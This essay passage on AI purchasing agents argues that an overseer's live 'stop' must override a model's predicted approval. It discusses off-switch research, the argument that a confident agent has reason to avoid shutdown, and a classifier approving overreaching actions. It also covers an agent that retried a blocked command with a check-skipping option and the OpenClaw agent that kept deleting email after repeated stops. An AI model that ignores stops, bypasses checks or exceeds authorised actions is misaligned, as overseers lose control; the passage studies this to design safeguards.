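If the model were wrong on 15% of orders in all 15 tested categories, there would be a 54% chance that at least one category passed by luck, so the usual random audit has to start as soon as a category is released. If nobody has taken over the job yet, whoever the company has put in charge of the finance office has to give the permissions in steps 3 and 4, because a vacancy gives the agent no authority of its own.

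This may be more work than necessary if the successor thinks much as her predecessor did. She can shorten it by giving the agent wider permissions, which may be sensible in a company where mistakes do little harm. But she should do that after the 180 blind answers, when she has some idea of what she is agreeing to.

### Anchoring and the old manager's privacy

The successor gives her first answers without seeing earlier ones, to avoid *anchoring*, people's tendency to give answers close to one they have already seen. If each order arrives marked "previously approved", she may approve it because that is easier than explaining a change. The model would then seem to fit her well, even though the data included none of her own views. The list of lapsed permissions carries the same risk. Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts, so if the list had a "renew all" button, she would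 probably renew everything.

Hiding all of the old manager's decisions and reasons from the successor would waste useful knowledge, though. The old manager may have refused a supplier because it forged a safety certificate, and the successor should know that before she judges orders from that supplier. The company can give her such facts at the start and hold back the old verdicts until she has made her own. It can then show her the orders on which the two managers differ, with the old manager's reasons, and let her revise. If the company keeps both her original and revised verdicts, it can see how often she changes her mind after seeing the old ones.

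The old manager's privacy is also at stake, because people can use a model of her to infer things she never agreed to reveal, such as whether she would have favoured a friend's firm or how her judgment changed when she was tired. *One Adapts to Any* warns that a model can reveal private information even after its developers remove user IDs, and suggests storing less about each person and keeping it for a shorter time. Removing the manager's name would do little to protect her, because a company usually has one finance manager at a time and the date of an answer is enough to identify her.

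This conflicts with the need to learn how managers differ. A reasonable compromise is to keep the record of what the outgoing manager decided, which the company needs for its accounts, and to delete her personal weights and notes once the handover is over. Until the handover ends, only the handover program should be able to query her model. The shared features can stay if they come from enough people. The company should have told her all this before it started collecting her answers.

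### Committees that change one member at a time

When the overseer is a committee, there may never be a clear handover. Suppose five people decide purchases by majority vote, and one seat changes each year. If the AI system modeled the committee as a single person, its prediction error would occasionally jump, and nothing in the model would explain why. It is better to record each member's vote, predict each member separately, and apply the voting rule to those predictions. Then, when a member leaves, the system only has to relearn the part of the model for that seat.

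The vote counts also show which predictions are most in doubt. An order that passed 3–2 can fail after a single replacement, while one that passed 5–0 would still pass after any two. After each change, the company should have the committee vote again on the close cases first.

A committee's formal decisions, such as a written purchasing rule, normally stay in force when its members change, just as a law stays in force after the legislators who passed it retire. A prediction of how the committee would vote doesn't have that authority, because the committee never voted on it. For standing approvals, a useful rule is for the AI system to ask again once the remaining members who voted for one no longer make up a majority of the committee. An approval that passed 4–1 would come up again after two of the four had left. The new members may fully agree with it, but then renewing it takes them only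 a minute.

### A new role, or a temporary absence

If the finance manager becomes head of operations, her views may not change, and the agent's old model may still predict them well. But she no longer has authority over the finance office's purchases. The agent should therefore check her current role, not just whether the approval came from her account. Otherwise she could keep approving orders out of habit, and the agent would keep accepting them.

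Her answers as finance manager are also imperfect evidence of what she will decide in her new job. She may have refused expensive machinery to protect the budget, and may now ask for it to keep a factory running. The company can reuse the weights that seem personal, such as her patience with late suppliers, but has to test them on orders from the new role. It should also keep her new answers out of the finance office's model, where they would look like drift.

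An overseer's illness calls for a pause rather than a handover. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* quotes the previous edition of the Restatement, under which a principal's incapacity has the same effect on the agent's authority as death, but only "during the period of incapacity". Under the Utah Code, however, incapacity ends a power of attorney unless it is durable, so people can arrange in advance for someone to act when they no longer can.

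The manager could do the same while she is well, by listing the permissions that should continue if she falls ill, such as paying for heating, and naming a deputy for the rest. Letting permissions continue is harder to justify for her than for a private person with nobody else to turn to, because her deputy can answer questions. Her other personal permissions should stop when the company learns that she can't do her job, and the deputy becomes the overseer until she is back. A holiday is different because she can still make decisions and gave her permissions knowing that she would sometimes be away.

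When a deputy fills in for a manager, the agent should keep the deputy's answers in a separate record. If it trained its model of the manager on them, then after six weeks with a cautious deputy the model would describe the deputy instead of her. When she returns, the permissions she gave the agent can resume without a full handover. But the deputy may have signed contracts or dropped suppliers, so she should first review those changes and decide which permissions still make sense.

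## Why must a live refusal override a predicted approval?

The finance manager is watching the purchasing agent's queue when the agent starts to renew a software contract. The overseer model predicts that she would approve, but she types "stop". Her message is a *revocation*, a live withdrawal of a permission that she gave earlier or that the agent only predicted. The agent could obey immediately, or it could treat the message as evidence and weigh it against thousands of past approvals. Weighing it fails when the model is both confident and out of date.

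### What a stop does to a confident model

Suppose that managers who disapprove of an action say stop 90% of the time, and managers who approve of it say stop 2% of the time by mistake. If $p$ is the model's probability of approval before the stop, Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

$$P(\text{approves}\mid\text{stop}) = \frac{0.02\,p}{0.02\,p + 0.90\,(1-p)}.$$

In other words, a stop divides the odds of approval by 45.

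| Model's view before the stop | Probability of approval after it |
|---|---|
| 97% sure of approval | 42% |
| 99.9% sure of approval | 96% |
| 99.9% sure if current, with a 5% chance of being stale and 30% disapproval if so | 58% |

An agent that acts whenever approval is more likely than not would stop in the first case and continue in the other two. The model's confidence comes from old answers, so it doesn't fall when the manager changes her mind. Her refusal is then the best evidence that the model is wrong, but the more confident the model is, the less weight the agent gives that evidence.

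Allowing for staleness helps, because the stop in the third case also raises the probability that the model is stale from 5% to 42%. But the agent would obey only if the company had set the initial probability of staleness at 7% or more, and nobody can estimate that probability to within two percentage points. A second stop would lower the 96% to 33% if the manager's mistakes were independent. But someone who misreads an order once will probably misread it again, so a confident agent could discount the second stop too.

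A fixed rule, under which the agent stops whatever its model predicts, avoids this problem and costs little. Say that a mistaken stop takes one minute to clear up and an unwanted order costs as much as 20 minutes of the manager's time. For every 1,000 actions she sees:

| | Cost of obeying her stops | Cost of ignoring them |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right 99.9% of the time | 20 minutes | 18 minutes |
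| Model is stale and she disapproves of 30% | 14 minutes | 90 hours |

### Why deference fades as an agent learns

Researchers have studied a closely related question, which is whether an AI system would leave its own off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human, but which is unsure how much an action is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. Let $U$ be the action's value to her, with switching off worth zero. A perfectly rational human allows the action exactly when $U \ge 0$, so proposing it is never worse than acting at once. If the action looks good on average, the gain from proposing it is

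$$\Delta = P(U<0)\times\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0],$$

which is the chance that the action is bad multiplied by the average harm if it is.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant, Rob, that is considering booking a hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Rob is therefore 90% confident that the booking would benefit her. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5, so Rob gains only 0.5 by asking. If the range were −1 to 99, Rob would be 99% confident and would gain only 0.005.

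Any human error can cancel such a small gain. For a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, and $\dot\pi$ is its slope, which measures how closely her choices follow the action's value. $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. As the robot becomes certain, $\sigma^2$ goes to zero and only the second term remains.

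A robot that is much less sure than its evidence warrants does its job badly, so designers can't solve this by making it doubt everything. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

Neth calculates that Rob does better by booking without asking if more than about 1.2% of Alice's answers are misleading. By the same calculation, one misleading answer in 10,000 is enough at 99% confidence.

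Requiring Rob to listen doesn't help either. Suppose 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, and she says no. The probability that she would like the hotel falls from 90% to about 16%, but Rob still books it, because a 16% chance of gaining 45 points outweighs an 84% chance of losing 5. He does this even though her refusal was probably sincere. Neth uses this kind of case to separate learning from deferring, since an agent may value the overseer's answer as information and still not do what she says.

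Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore Alice if its beliefs are reasonable, but points out that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying a person's values correctly. If Rob's obedience depends on its starting beliefs, designers have to specify those beliefs correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard. A stale overseer model's beliefs, for example, were reasonable when the company trained it but are now out of date.

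### Obedience under a wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a human who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot uses the orders to estimate what she wants, then does whatever the estimate favours. If its model of her is right, the best such robot serves her better on average than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

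The advantage can vanish if the model is wrong. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient and still eventually did as well as possible. For example, the purchasing agent's model might cover only price and delivery time when the manager begins to care about factory conditions. Her refusals would then look like random mistakes, so the agent would have more reason to ignore them even though they reflected her new concern.

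Milli and colleagues propose that the robot obey every order for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation) and test whether its model fits those orders. If it doesn't, the robot keeps obeying. This improved the results when the model was missing features. But the robot runs the test only at the start, and the researchers assume that the human's preferences never change. A model of the manager could pass the test in January and be out of date by April. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

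### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that, in their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them what she wants, and then decide for itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, developed this into an objection called *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply to the Berkeley group of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. According to this objection, a robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't. But the robot could observe her until it had learned everything observation can teach. Her order to stop would then give it no new information, so it would have no reason left to defer. A robot that can foresee this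 already has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it expects to serve her wishes better later.

It doesn't help to give the robot doubts that no evidence can settle, because it would just act on the average of the remaining possibilities. If it believed that its overseer's behaviour revealed nothing about her wishes, it would have no reason to defer to her.

Drift weakens one step of this argument, because nobody can finish learning about a person who keeps changing. A stop from the finance manager therefore always gives the agent some new information. But the agent could estimate how often she changes and give her stop only as much weight as that estimate justifies. It does this in the 58% case above, and carries on.

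### A prediction only stands in for permission

When the manager tells the agent to stop, she gives it evidence of what she wants and also changes what it may do. The agent may rely on a prediction only as a substitute for her answer, so it can't keep relying on one after she has answered. If it acts on the prediction anyway, it puts its own estimate of what she wants above what she actually said, and she is no longer its overseer.

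A live refusal should override a predicted approval even if the prediction is accurate. Suppose a manager cancels a contract renewal, and the agent could prove that she will regret it by Friday. She is still entitled to cancel it, even for a bad reason, because she is responsible for the budget. A human employee could argue with her but couldn't sign the contract after she refused.

The law on revocation is similar. Under the Restatement of Agency, a summary of American case law, a principal can revoke an agent's authority even after promising not to. The principal may owe damages, but the authority still ends once the agent has notice, and an agent can have notice of a message it received but never read. The exception is for powers that protect someone other than the principal, such as a lender's power to sell a borrower's collateral, but the purchasing agent holds no such power.

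A supplier who doesn't know about the revocation may still be able to hold the company to an order the agent places afterwards. This is a practical reason to cut off the agent's access to the ordering system as well as telling it to stop.

Rules on consent are similar. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time, and requires companies to make withdrawing as easy as consenting. Anything a company lawfully did with the data before the withdrawal remains lawful. In English medical practice, a patient who is able to decide can withdraw consent during a procedure. The doctor should normally stop, but if stopping immediately would endanger the patient's life, the doctor may continue until it is safe to stop. None of these rules allows anyone to continue because they predict the person will consent again.

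### Consent read too broadly

AI systems already approve some actions that users haven't authorized. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier, which approves or blocks actions in the user's place, on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user authorized. The classifier approved about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, when a user asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier took the request to include overwriting the change's history. It could make the same mistake when the user had approved a similar action once before. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

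The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. So in some of the nine misses, a person may have refused an action that the classifier would have approved. The same mistake could easily happen after a stop, because the finance manager's old approvals are still in the log.

When one AI agent gives work to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so the task can look fully authorized even when it isn't. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check each task when it is delegated. The check should also cover stops, or the second agent may keep carrying out an order that the manager has cancelled.

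### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, an AI agent reportedly kept deleting Summer Yue's email after she had told it several times to stop. Fortune (2026) describes Yue as a director of alignment and safety research at Meta. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps.

Yue had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software condenses a long session to make room for more text. Yue says her instruction disappeared in the process.

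Willison (2026) describes her timestamped screenshots. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash every email older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. She ran to the computer and shut down the processes by hand.

The evidence for this account is Yue's own posts and screenshots, which the news reports repeat. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) uses the cautious wording that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. The extent of the damage is also unclear. The agent said it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, according to an exchange reproduced in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, but people can usually recover such emails.

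Compaction could explain why the agent started without approval, but not why three later messages failed to stop it. A likely reason appears in release notes that OpenClaw (2026) published just afterwards. The program has a list of phrases that halt the agent, and the new version added "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that", among others. Two of Yue's three messages match the new entries, so the old version had probably passed them to the AI model as ordinary conversation, though the notes don't mention her case. According to them, a phrase still works only if it is the whole message. Her third message, "Stop don't do anything", isn't among the examples they list, so it might fail even now.

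When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent answered that it did and had violated it. This is poor evidence against her explanation, because the model could have read the instruction in her question. The agent also said it had saved a rule to its memory to always get approval first. Saving a rule doesn't ensure that the model will follow it, and the models Lu and colleagues tested usually failed to apply their notes about withdrawn preferences.

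### Impostors, threats and confusion

A fixed rule will sometimes make the agent obey a stop it should have ignored. For example, someone who steals the manager's phone could halt the company's purchasing. But a false stop causes a delay, while a thief who could *lift* a stop could spend the company's money. The company should therefore accept stops on weak proof of identity and require strong proof to lift them. It can telephone the manager about a suspicious stop while the orders wait. If one channel keeps producing false stops, the company can close it, as long as she has another. The program that handles stops should read only her own channels, because text on a supplier's website isn't a message from her.

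Someone might also threaten the manager until she says stop. Obeying a coerced stop usually does less harm than ignoring a genuine one. That may not be true if the attacker wants the stop itself, for example because the agent pays the security guards or runs the fraud checks. People should identify such functions in advance, take them out of the manager's sole control, and require two people's approval to halt them. The agent must not make this exception on its own during an emergency.

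The rule seems harder to defend when the overseer may be incapacitated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. Milli and colleagues give a similar example of a child who accidentally switches a car to manual driving. But neither child was ever the car's overseer, so the solution is to decide who controls the switch before the car leaves. The agent should not be the one to judge whether its overseer is still competent, because it could then escape any stop.

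If the finance manager is ill or confused, her order to stop should therefore remain in force until her deputy lifts it. Similarly, under the Uniform Rights of the Terminally Ill Act, an American model law from 1989, people must be of sound mind to give instructions about withholding life support, but can revoke them whatever their mental condition.

### Actions that are dangerous to halt

Some actions do more harm if they are left half finished than if they are finished or never started. If the agent stops after taking money from one account but before crediting another, the money is in neither. A robot that switches off while holding a heavy load may drop it.

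For such actions, a stop has to mean reaching a safe state. People should write the steps before the agent starts work, and an ordinary program should enforce them with a time limit. The purchasing agent might have ten minutes to complete or reverse a transfer already under way. It would not be allowed to place a new order during that time, even one that would make the earlier orders more useful.

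If the agent could choose the steps itself, it might treat finishing safely as simply finishing the task. In Yue's screenshots, the OpenClaw agent added a comment to one of its own commands to keep looping until it had cleared everything old.

### A stop rule for the purchasing agent

The stop has to work without the agent's cooperation because, according to the theory, a confident agent has reasons to avoid it. A separate program should receive the manager's messages directly and hold the passwords for the ordering and payment systems. When the manager sends a stop, the program withdraws the agent's access, so the agent has no chance to summarise, lose or weigh the message first.

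The scope of a stop should depend on her words, with any doubt resolved in favour of stopping more.

| What the manager says | What stops |
|---|---|
| "Not this one" | That order, and the same purchase by any other route |
| "Stop buying from them" | Every order from that supplier, including scheduled orders, retries and work passed to other agents |
| "Stop", or anything unclear | Everything the agent is doing |

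The phrase "by any other route" matters because agents look for ways around obstacles. In one type of case from Anthropic's incident log, a safety check blocked an agent's command, and the agent retried it with an option that skipped the check. If the manager refuses a $6,000 order, the agent must not split it into two $3,000 orders.

A stop has no expiry date unless she sets one. Permissions should expire, because a forgotten permission lets the agent go on acting in her name without anyone noticing. A forgotten stop is less dangerous, because somebody waiting for an order will complain. The program can send her a weekly list of active stops.

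Only the manager, or a person who has taken over her authority, may lift a stop. She must confirm her identity and say what may resume. The company can let many employees stop the agent without letting any of them restart it. Silence doesn't lift a stop, and neither does approval of a different order or a message from another AI system that claims to speak for her.

An overseer's refusal also stands when the model predicts that she has changed her mind. The model learned mostly from answers she gave before she refused, so it may predict approval again a minute later, and her refusal would then last only until the agent's next prediction. Even a good model would eventually make a mistake. If it had a 1% chance each day of wrongly concluding that she had changed her mind, the chance of it overriding her refusal within 100 working days would be 63%.

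The prediction is still useful for deciding when to ask her. If she stopped buying from a supplier because of late deliveries, and its deliveries have since been on time for three months, the program can tell her this and ask if she wants to resume. It should ask once and then wait for new facts, because repeated requests would wear her down and she might click yes just to end them.

After she lifts a stop, she can approve individual orders straight away. Before the agent starts predicting her approval again, the model should pass the nine-order check the company uses at a handover, limited to the affected category. If the model fails, the agent should keep asking her until the company repairs it.
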